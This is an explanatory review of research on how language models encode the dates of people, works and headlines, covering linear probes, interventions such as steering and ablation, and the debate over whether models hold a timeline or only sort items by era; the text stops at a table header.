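# How language models represent dates, eras and the order of events

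## What it means for a language model to encode time

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, much of which contains dates, such as the years of birth and death in a biography or the week of a news story. The model predicts better when it takes these dates into account. After "Charles Darwin died in the year", 1882 is a better continuation than 1682, so something inside a well-trained model must distinguish the two. Researchers who study how models encode time investigate which internal numbers vary with dates, how those numbers are organised, and whether the model's output depends on them.

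Researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to encode time. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used a linear formula to recover the approximate year of death of historical figures from the internal numbers of Meta's Llama-2 models, and took this as evidence that the models represent time. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) recovered much of the same information from static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words it occurs with. These embeddings don't process sentences, so the formula's success cannot by itself show that a model contains a timeline.

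### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Names often span several tokens. Barenholtz found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, split 97% of a large set of place names and personal names into more than one token. Years can split too. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". Researchers usually examine the last token of a name, because at the first token the model cannot yet tell one person from others whose names begin the same way.

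Each token starts as a list of numbers, or vector, which the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings each position a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. The second, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, associates MLPs with retrieving facts.

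Both parts add their output to the existing vector. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

This running sum is called the residual stream, and the list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to the sum, an early layer's contribution stays in it unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation can contain earlier contributions that no longer have any effect.

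### The linear probe

A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for years of death, a researcher takes n people whose years of death are known, runs each name through the model, and saves the activation at the name's last token in a chosen layer. The saved activations form a table A with one row per person, and the years form a column Y. The probe is a list of weights W, one for each number in an activation, chosen so that the weighted sum of those numbers is close to the person's year of death.

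Ordinary least squares would choose the weights with the smallest squared error. With thousands of weights to adjust, though, it would also fit accidents of the particular names on the list. Ridge regression, the usual choice, puts a price on large weights:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error in years, the second is the squared size of the weights, and λ sets the trade-off between them. I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting with an item left out and checking the prediction for that item. Most versions also fit a constant, which ridge regression normally leaves unpenalised.

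The penalty does not replace a test on new people. A regression with 4,096 weights and 1,000 names can usually match any list of years, including a random one. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set and score it on a test set of different people. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which measures how well a probe predicts random labels for the same items. If the score for real labels is not much higher, the probe's flexibility may explain that score.

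Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a probe fitted on people other than those below had weights of 200 and 100 and a constant of 1000. The predicted year of death would be 1000 + 200 × (first number) + 100 × (second number). The years of death below are real, but the activations are invented.

| Test person | Year of death | Activation | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante Alighieri | 1321 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1300 |
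| William Shakespeare | 1616 | (3.0, 0.5) | 1650 |
| Charles Darwin | 1882 | (3.5, 2.5) | 1950 |
| Carl Sagan | 1996 | (4.0, 1.0) | 1900 |

There are two common ways to score this. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who names the average year, here about 1704, for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

The errors are 21, 34, 68 and 96 years, so R² is 1 − 15,437/271,381, or 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average year scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the dates, not on the years themselves. The probe puts Darwin and Sagan in the wrong order, so each is one place off, and the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of people, gives 0.8.

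Rank correlation and R² can disagree. Adding 300 years to every prediction leaves the rank correlation at 0.8 but lowers R² to −0.35. The opposite failure, a high R² despite poor ordering, is easier to miss. A rule that records only whether someone died before or after 1750, and guesses the average death year of the two people on that side, has an R² of 0.82 but cannot order Dante and Shakespeare. An encoding that places things in a broad period, but not at a position within it, is an era code. An era code can have a high R² over a long stretch of history, which is central to much of the argument over whether models have a timeline.

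The weights also define a direction, which in the toy plane is (2, 1). Moving an activation in that direction raises the predicted year, while moving it at right angles, for example by adding (1, −2), does not change the prediction. A time direction is the equivalent in a space of thousands of dimensions, and projections onto it rise with the date of the thing named.

### Decodable is not the same as used

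A good test score shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. A property can be decodable but unused for fairly mundane reasons.

An earlier generation of models could encode tense even when their training task did not require it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the resulting encoders about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These encoders started from pretrained word vectors. In a companion experiment with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. Most of the information about tense had apparently come from the pretrained vectors and persisted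 through training.

The probe may also supply structure that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this worry about their own maps. If a model had only a separate marker for each country, a probe could multiply each marker by that country's latitude, placing every city at the centre of its country. A probe could do the same with markers for centuries. The model would then represent the centuries in no particular order, and the probe would have learned their order from the training dates.

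To find out what the model uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. This change is called an intervention. Some interventions alter the weights, but three kinds alter activations.

Patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. For example, while the model processes "Charles Darwin died in the year", a researcher replaces one layer's activation at the last token of the name with the activation from the same layer at the last token of "Dante Alighieri". If the continuation moves from the nineteenth century to the fourteenth, the answer depends on something in the inserted activation. That may not be the date itself, because the patch also transfers everything else the activation encodes about Dante. A narrower patch transfers only the component along a candidate time direction.

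Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is a number that scales it. In the toy example, adding (2, 1) once raises the predicted year by 500.

Ablation takes something out. To ablate a direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (2, 1), Darwin's activation of (3.5, 2.5) becomes (−0.3, 0.6), and the toy probe then returns 1000 for him, as it would for the other three. These operations change the probe's output by arithmetic alone, so the useful test is whether they also change the model's next words.

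Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. A probe could decode parts of speech with 90% accuracy and the beginnings of phrases with 85%. Removing the part-of-speech information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so the amount removed does not explain the whole drop. Removing the information about phrase beginnings did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have processed it.

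The best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the statistical reason. Suppose an activation has two numbers, dates affect only the first, and some unrelated disturbance affects both equally. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the disturbance, so its weights point along (1, −1). A later date moves the activation along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's weights would also change the second number, which dates don't affect. Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, for a probe of true and false statements, the internal features best aligned with the probe's weights need not be those that drive the model's behaviour.

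Interventions can also mislead. If an ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information in a second place, as Barez and colleagues point out. If steering works, it may do so by disturbing several things at once, or through a route the model does not normally use. Still, an intervention that shifts dates in the expected direction, and shifts them more than a random change of the same size, is much better evidence that the model uses the information than any probe score.

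### What "time" can refer to

Talk of a model's "sense of time" runs together several things that need separate tests.

| Notion | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of an entity | When did Cleopatra die? |
| Written year or month | "The lease ends in March 1987." |
| Order of events in a text | "Ana locked the door after she had fed the cat." Which came first? |
| Period of the training data | "The president of the United States is", continued by a model whose training text all dates from 2015 |
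| Order of training | Did the model meet this name early or late in its training? |
| The model's own present | "In 2024 there", continued with "was" or "will"; or "What year is it?" |
| Knowledge cutoff | After what date does the training data hold nothing? |

An entity's date is a fact the model has to recall, since the name "Cleopatra" contains no digits. A written year is already in the text, but we still need to explain how the model turns its digits into a quantity that is closer to some years than to others. The two kinds of date can conflict within a single title, as in George Orwell's *1984*, which was published in 1949. Events in a text can also have an order when the people involved have no dates at all. The sentence about Ana mentions events in the reverse of the order in which they happened, and only "after" and "had fed" indicate this.

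The remaining notions of time concern the model and its training. The period of the training data affects weights throughout the model and is not tied to any particular token. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguish two senses of the model's current year. The associative current year is the first year for which the model is more likely to use present or future tense than past tense in sentences such as "In 2024 there …". The declarative current year is the one it states when asked. The knowledge cutoff differs from both, since a model can give the right year when the prompt contains it but have no information about that year's events.

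*Fresh in memory* shows how far two of these notions can diverge: an entity's date and its training-order recency, meaning how late in training it appeared. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on successive batches of facts about famous people, replacing each real name with a made-up one. One item gives the birth date of "sjdhf" as the 1st century BC. If that item is in the final batch, the person is ancient but the information is the newest the model has. A probe for date should put "sjdhf" near one end of its scale, and a probe for training-order recency should put it at the opposite end.

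Ordinary training data rarely separates the date of an event from the date when the text about it was written. Only documents written in 2019 or later can report an event from 2019, so the two dates tend to rise together. A probe trained to find one of them may be partly picking up the other.

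## The direction for when a person lived or a work appeared

A model that can complete "Carl Sagan died in the year" must connect his name with 1996, though the name itself contains no date. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such connections in two families of open models, Llama-2 and Pythia. They fitted ridge-regression probes to the models' activations for tens of thousands of names and titles, and found directions in the activations along which the dates get later. Both families are old and far weaker than current models, but later studies still reuse the data and the method.

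### Three lists of dated items

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists covering very different stretches of time. The longest has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. It includes at most the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They judged fame by a person's entry number in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and admit that this measure is imperfect. The limit would allow 105,000 names over the 3,000 years, so many decades fall well short of it.

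Another list has 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so the creator's name comes first, as in "Stephen King's It". All the works of one creator are in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise a probe could date an unseen Queen song from the band alone.

The remaining list has 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, from news desks that cover current events. The date here is the publication date, and a reader can often infer it from the wording. For example, "Socially Distanced" is enough to place the headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" in 2020, even for a reader who recalls nothing about that year's pilgrimage. A good score on headlines is therefore weaker evidence of stored dates than a good score on people.

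### Accuracy by layer and model size

By default, Gurnee and Tegmark ran each item through a model with nothing before it except the start-of-text marker. They saved the activation at the item's last token in every layer and fitted a separate probe for each layer. The probes' accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits earlier research that traced models' recall of facts to MLPs in the early and middle layers, typically at the last token of a name.

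Larger models did better. The table shows R² on test items, measured 60% of the way through the layers, for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Each cell gives the value for a linear probe, then for a nonlinear one.

| Model | Figures | Works | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.564 / 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.645 / 0.656 |
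| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 / 0.839 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

The Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap comes from the amount of training text, since Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The two families also differ in other ways, so this remains a guess.

The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which could fit bends and thresholds that a weighted sum cannot. It never scored more than 0.014 higher than the linear probe, and on the 7B model's headlines it scored almost 0.1 lower, presumably because it overfit the training items. So a weighted sum recovers nearly everything that this more flexible probe could find. The dates need not lie along a straight line inside the model, though, because activations could trace a curve and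 still have projections onto some direction that rise with the year.

### Changing the prompt and shrinking the probe

A language model seems to produce date information at a name whether or not the context requires it. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by putting different text before the items, and found that asking directly for a book's release date made little or no difference. Producing the information at the name makes sense because almost any question could follow.

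Writing names in capitals did lower the scores somewhat, probably because the model then has more trouble recognising the name from its tokens. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them more, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Irrelevant text before the name should hardly matter if the date were a fixed property of the name. For headlines, accuracy improved when they added a full stop and probed there instead of at the last word. The model seems to store a summary of the sentence at the full stop.

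A separate worry is that a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a good deal. To address this, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted probes to only the top few. Over the first few components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². This suggests that the rough order of dates is among the more prominent patterns in the activations, but that turning that order into actual years takes many more weights. The top few components also separated types of item, such as songs and books. But the model may not use a prominent pattern, and a difference in vocabulary between eras could be just as prominent as a date.

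### Holding out centuries and types

None of these checks rules out the possibility that the model has a separate marker for each century and the probe supplies their order. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes on data that left out a whole period, such as a century of historical figures, a decade of works or a year of headlines. If the markers had no order inside the model, a probe trained without eighteenth-century names would have no basis for placing that century relative to the others.

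They scored this test with proximity error, which for each item is the share of other items whose predicted dates are closer to the item's true date than its own predicted date is. Suppose a probe dates Dante's death to 1300, Shakespeare's to 1650, Darwin's to 1950 and Sagan's to 1900. Darwin died in 1882, so the prediction for him is 68 years off, while the prediction for Sagan is 18 years from 1882. One of the three other predictions is closer, so Darwin's error is 1/3. Sagan died in 1996, and his error is also 1/3 because the prediction for Darwin is closer to that year than the prediction for Sagan. Dante and Shakespeare score 0, so the average is about 0.17. Random predictions give 0.5. The measure adjusts for crowding, so an error of twenty years raises the score more in a period with many names than in one with few.

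The table below gives Llama-2-70B's average proximity errors. The last two rows come from a similar test in which the probe's training data lacked one type of item, such as films.

| Training data of the probe | Figures | Works | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period included | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Period held out | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |
| Type included | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| Type held out | 0.149 | 0.271 | 0.219 |

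Leaving a century out of the probe's training data barely affects the figures. In the same test on places, leaving out a country raised the error in the 70B model from 0.071 to 0.164. Time may be easier because most centuries have neighbours on both sides, so the probe can interpolate the eighteenth century, for example, from the seventeenth and nineteenth.

This is good evidence against one unordered marker per century. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that it doesn't rule out markers altogether, since a model could have overlapping ones that cross century boundaries. A marker for the Enlightenment, for example, would connect the late seventeenth century with the eighteenth, and the probe could use it to place the missing century. They conjecture something similar, a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each item encoded as a mixture of the nearest points.

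Proximity error is also too coarse to show fine ordering. An average error of 0.115 means that, on average, 11.5% of the names had predictions closer to a person's true date than the person's own prediction. That is more names than a modern century contains, since a century with the full 350 people per decade makes up about 9% of the figures. A probe could reach this score by placing people in roughly the right era but ordering them poorly within it. Barenholtz reproduced the Llama-2 results on the same figures in 2026 and argues that associations between words would account for much of that sorting into eras.

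Training a probe without one type of item tests whether the dates of different types share one direction. Holding out a type of historical figure made almost no difference. Works had the highest error, at 0.271, though their rank correlation stayed high. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this error to an offset that arises because the types are unevenly spread over the decades. A probe trained without films may put them in roughly the right order but date them all too early or too late. The types would then share a direction but have different starting points. Gurnee and Tegmark describe works as the main exception, but the error for headlines also rose by about half in the 70B model.

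### Time neurons

The probes still leave open whether the model uses any of this. Gurnee and Tegmark approached that question through single neurons. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It computes a number a from the activation h and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the residual stream. Leaving out a gating step that Llama-2 also performs,

a = f(w_in · h), and h becomes h + a·w_out

where w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights and f is a fixed function. A neuron whose input weights point along the time direction responds to dates, and one whose output weights do so can alter them. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. Next-token prediction alone had shaped these neurons, with no dates supplied as labels, and some of them predicted dates fairly well by themselves.

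One of these neurons in the 7B model is L19.3610, neuron 3610 in layer 19. Its correlation with the release dates of works is 0.77. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on it using prompts that name a famous song, film or book and its creator, and end with "was written in 19". Llama-2 writes years one digit at a time, so the next token determines the decade. They fixed the neuron's value at every token, tried a range of values, and tracked the most probable continuations. In all three cases, changing this single neuron could change the predicted decade.

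This causal evidence is narrow because it comes from one neuron, three works and a prompt that already placed the date in the twentieth century. It also doesn't show that the model gets dates from the full direction that the probe found, which combines thousands of numbers.

Gurnee and Tegmark also ablated another time neuron, L18.9387, by setting it to zero while the 7B model processed Wikipedia articles. They listed the ten tokens whose prediction worsened most. Nine were the first tokens of album or song titles, and none was part of a date. In one passage, about a single "released in June 1993", the loss rose by 2.25 where the title of the single's album began. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the correct token fell to about a tenth of its original value.

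Seven of the ten passages mention a date between 1991 and 1993. The model may use the date to narrow down which album is likely, and do worse without it. Or the neuron may respond to pop music of the early 1990s, and correlate with release dates because so many of the listed works are songs. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations. For L19.3610, two of the ten worst-hit tokens were digits of a year, but the largest increase in loss was only 1.08. Lists of the worst-hit tokens also don't show the average effect. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses temporal features. The pinning experiment partly supports this, but the ablations leave it unclear what the neurons are for.

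### Predicting the date the model states

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, changed the probe's target to the model's own answers, right or wrong. They asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" about 1,000 well-known people, then tried to predict its answers from the activation at the last token of the person's name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

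A probe can be trained on true dates or on the dates the model states, and the choice affects what its score measures. Suppose that a poet was born in 1850, but the model answers 1880 and the activation at his name also encodes 1880. A probe that reads 1880 has read the activation correctly, but this counts as an error against the true date and a success against the stated one. A score against true dates therefore depends on both the accuracy of the model's dates and how the model encodes them. A score against stated dates isolates the link between activation and answer, but it could be excellent even if the model had every date wrong. Heinzerling and Inui also studied death years, and their sample includes Spock, who died in 2263 according to Wikidata. That date is fictional, but one can still test whether the activation predicts the model's answer.

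Another difference is that Gurnee and Tegmark mostly used bare names, with no question before them. A model processes text from left to right, so when "In what year was" comes before "Popper", the activation at "Popper" may already contain a partly computed answer.

The regression was partial least squares (PLS), which compresses the activations to a few directions chosen for their relation to the target. Let X be the table of activations and y the column of stated years, both with their averages subtracted. The first component is the direction of length 1 along which the activations covary most with the years:

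w₁ = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

PLS then removes the part of the data that this component accounts for, finds the next component in what is left, and repeats this until it has k components. The prediction is a weighted sum of the k projections. Unlike PLS, principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, without using the years.

The first PLS component also has an advantage for editing, because it points in the direction in which dates move the activation. In the two-number example from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dates affect only the first number. Ordinary regression still gives weights along (1, −1), but the first PLS component is (1, 0) because the second number does not covary with the date.

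For birth years in Llama-2-13B, PLS reached an R² of 0.91 with seven components, and four were enough to reach 95% of that score. Llama-2-7B reached 0.90, Mistral 7B 0.89 and Falcon 7B 0.75. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among the people, the regression showed no relationship. They also used far fewer components than the 50 to 100 principal components that, by their account, the earlier probes needed. Their people were more famous, the property was different, and the target was the model's own answer, so 0.91 does not mean that they found a better encoding than the 0.804 for years of death in the same model.

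### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui next asked whether changing the activation changes the answer, and they defined what an orderly encoding would look like. Take three people with birth years q_h > q_i > q_j and activations x_h, x_i and x_j. The representation is monotonic if there is one vector u such that

x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0

The differences between people's representations then all point in the same direction, and a later year always lies farther along it. The spacing can be uneven, so a monotonic encoding could put more distance between 1850 and 1860 than between 1860 and 1900.

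No real model could satisfy this literally, since the activations for two people also differ in nationality, profession and much else. Heinzerling and Inui instead test a consequence by adding increasing multiples of a PLS direction to one person's activation and checking whether the year in the model's answer rises with the multiple. They edit five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name. A multiple of 1 or −1 corresponds roughly to the most extreme values among the people used to fit the regression.

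For Karl Popper, whose birth year is 1902, edits along three of the components produced these answers from Llama-2-13B:

| Edit weight | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
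| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |

Component 5 gives the best results. The year never moves in the wrong direction, and the rank correlation between weight and answer is 0.98. But the year moves very unevenly, which rank correlation does not measure. Over the 21 weights that Heinzerling and Inui list, the model gives only eight different years, and the same range of weights moves the year for Popper forward by 110 years but back by only 22.

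Pushing component 1 towards earlier dates makes the birth year the model gives for Popper drop from 1883 to 1619, stay there, return to 1888 and then fall to 1815, though the component's rank correlation is still 0.91. Component 2 works in only one direction, and component 6 has a rank correlation of only 0.39. So the component most closely related statistically to the stated years was not the best one for changing them, even though its direction has a theoretical advantage.

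Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenization and the frequency of certain numerals in the training text may cause the jumps. When they edited the population of the German town of Zittau, the model's answer went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, which match the populations of China and the world. The years the model gives for Popper might similarly be ones it is more likely to produce in general.

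Across 100 people left out of the regression, birth-year edits had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the answers. The same edits also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that changed only the birth year could place a person's death before their birth. But the effects extend well beyond such pairs. Heinzerling and Inui applied the edits for each property to questions about the others, including population, elevation and longitude. In Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property they meant to change and 0.58 for the rest. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.65 against 0.53.

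In the 7B model, editing one property was hardly more specific than editing another. Heinzerling and Inui think the properties may share general directions for small and large numbers, which the model turns into years or metres depending on the question. If so, a "birth-year direction" could be largely a direction for larger numbers. The larger model seems to have more specific directions as well, but comparing two models gives only weak evidence of a trend.

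### Later models

Several groups have repeated parts of this work. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) applied PLS to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and five components predicted birth years with an R² above 0.8 in all three. They also made the behavioural test harder by asking whether one person was born before another, rather than asking for a year, and by editing only the activation of the person named second.

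Edits along the first PLS component flipped more answers than edits along random directions, for both birth and death years, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. This is evidence that the model uses the same direction for questions about order as for questions about dates. But El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer as a success, whether or not it changed in the direction that the new date required, so some of the flips may come from disruption. Qwen2.5-7B was also poor at the comparison before any edits. With the best of ten wordings, it answered only 58% of these yes-or-no questions correctly.

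Size seems to matter in the newer models too. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used PLS to predict celebrities' birth years from the activation at the question mark. The rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.03 for Llama-3.2-1B, where the earlier birth years in particular had no clear structure. They kept only the people for whom the model answered correctly, so the small model could state these dates even though PLS could not put them in order. It may encode them in a way that one or two linear components miss. AlQuabeh and colleagues also warn that PLS can make unevenly spaced numbers look more regular than they are, because it fits its projection to the known values.

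In the most direct replication, *Concept Incongruence* (2025), Bai, Peng and colleagues reused the list of songs, films and books. They asked models for the works' release dates and fitted ridge probes to the activations. Rank correlations were 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Gemma-2-9B, with root-mean-square errors of 7.3 and 8.2 years.

They then told the models to play a historical character, such as Marilyn Monroe. In Llama, the probe's typical error on questions about the terms of US presidents rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years, though the order stayed almost intact. For works, the error rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years, but Llama's accuracy on questions such as whether a film came out in a given year fell from 85% to 39%. Bai and colleagues attribute this loss to the shift in the encoding of time. The 0.4-year rise in error for works looks much too small to explain it. The role may well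 have changed how the model answers rather than what it encodes. For instance, the model might answer in character that a film from after the character's time doesn't exist.

Bai and colleagues also conclude that models don't encode the year of a death precisely. They gave Llama prompts that paired a person with a year, and trained probes to tell whether the person was still alive in that year. The probes did worse the closer the year was to the death. Imprecise encoding would produce this pattern, but the task also requires the model to compare the date of death with the year in the prompt, and errors in that comparison could produce it too.

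These studies appeared in 2024 and 2025 and examined activations only in models from 2024 or earlier. They extend the finding to a second generation of small open models but provide little evidence about the much larger systems in use today.

*Concept Incongruence* divides the works into five-year groups and reports rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.31 within the groups, compared with 0.87 overall. Bai and colleagues take this to mean that the model captures broad temporal order but not precise years. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because release years within a five-year group have a standard deviation of about 1.4 years, much smaller than the typical error of 7.3 years. If the errors are unrelated to the dates, the expected correlation is about 1.4/√(1.4² + 7.3²), or 0.19, close to the average of 0.18 over the 14 groups. The low correlations are therefore consistent with errors of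 similar size across the whole timeline, and do not by themselves show that the model only sorts works into eras.

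## Whether the direction is a timeline or a sorting by era

Shakespeare died in 1616 and John Milton in 1674. A model that places people on a timeline would put Milton later, while one that sorts them by era might record only that both belonged to the seventeenth century, without ordering them. Over three thousand years of history, a probe can get a high R² from either encoding, and researchers disagree about which one the probes have found.

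### From a probe score to a world model

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their study as a test between two hypotheses. Language models might learn only a huge collection of correlations, or they might learn a compact model of the process that produced their training data, which is called a world model. Their case for the world model runs roughly as follows:

1. Probes predict dates for names that were not used to fit them, so the activations contain information about dates.
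2. A weighted sum recovers nearly everything that a more flexible probe can, so the information has a simple, linear form.
3. Probes still work on centuries missing from their training data, and mostly on new types of item, so the model has a common scale and not just a pile of separate labels.
4. Some single neurons track dates, and changing one of them can change the decade the model predicts, so the model uses the information.

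They conclude that models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but only conjecture that these ingredients support a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction.

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but not the conclusion. He argued that finding something that correlates with time is not the same as finding a causal model with meaning.

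*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes conditions that would make this dispute easier to settle. For a network to have a world model, a simple function, such as a linear probe, must recover some state of the world from its activations. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers that state from the input data. It is "emergent" only if the output doesn't contain that state in an equally simple form, and "causal" only if it affects some aspect of the output.

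The "learned" condition is the difficult one. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world. They say more work would be needed to show that the chronology Gurnee and Tegmark found is learned in this sense.

### Dates in static embeddings

Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static word embeddings. He argues that if a probe can recover dates from these embeddings, then a probe's accuracy on names it wasn't trained on cannot show whether a language model represents the world or only associations between words. He claims only that this evidence fails to show that language models have a timeline, not that they lack one.

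An early version of his study, with 194 historical figures, shows how such vectors can encode a date. People born earlier had vectors more similar to those of "ancient", "greek" and "mythology", while people born later had vectors more similar to those of "industrial" and "revolution". A vector's similarity to "modern" minus its similarity to "ancient" had a correlation of 0.63 with the person's birth year.

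The revised version uses the same historical figures and the same training and test sets as Gurnee and Tegmark. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so "Charles Darwin" lies midway between "Charles" and "Darwin". With three widely used sets of word vectors, R² for year of death was 0.42 (Word2Vec), 0.50 (GloVe) and 0.57 (fastText), compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. The median error was 175 years for GloVe, 133 for Pythia-2.8B and 95 for Llama-2-7B.

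Averaging is a crude way to represent a person, because "Charles" brings in associations with every other Charles. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each entity, even when people share a name. These vectors cover 63% of the figures. For those figures, they reached an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.73 for Pythia-2.8B.

The comparison favors the static vectors. Each vector already belongs to the right person, while a language model has to work out who is meant from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which Barenholtz says is the source of the dataset. He calls the result an existence proof and not a fair contest. Text about a historical person also tends to contain years, so a person's vector could reflect dates written near the name as well as the vocabulary of an era. The result shows that fixed associations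 can encode a person's date about as well as Llama-2-7B does, but it doesn't show which associations encode it.

The models' processing does add accuracy. When Barenholtz averaged the language models' own input vectors for the tokens of a name, predictions from that average were much less accurate than predictions from later layers. He finds that most of the accuracy added by context comes from placing people in the right century.

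### Ordering people within a century

That finding is central to the era-code reading. A perfect century label would explain 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Even a label for three eras, divided at 500 and 1400, would explain 80%, slightly more than Llama-2-7B's probe does. But the model must distinguish more than these three eras. People who died after 1385 make up three fifths of the list, and if the model placed them all at the middle of that period, half of them would be at least 160 years off. Llama-2-7B's median error for all figures is 95 years.

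Barenholtz measured order within centuries by subtracting each century's average from both the true and the predicted years, then correlating the remainders. The correlation was 0.05 for GloVe and Word2Vec, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.12 for Llama-2-7B. He argues that a timeline should put people in order within a century, and that the language models' advantage over word vectors is smallest there.

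A noisy timeline would also produce a low correlation. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is 100/√12, or about 29 years. An encoding with errors of a few hundred years will hardly order people who died in the same century, even if it is perfectly continuous. The list covers nearly three thousand years, so almost all the variance lies between centuries, regardless of what the model contains.

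The size of the effect can be estimated, though the calculation comes from none of the studies discussed. Suppose the model encodes each person's true year plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. If s is the standard deviation of the true years, the best linear prediction from this encoding has

R² = s²/(s² + σ²), so σ = s√((1 − R²)/R²)

Barenholtz gives s as 482 years for figures with an entity vector and 396 for the rest, or roughly 455 combined. That makes σ about 240 years for Llama-2-7B (455 × √(0.22/0.78)), so the correlation within a century should be 0.12 (29/√(29² + σ²)).

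| Representation | R² | Implied σ (years) | Expected correlation within centuries | Measured |
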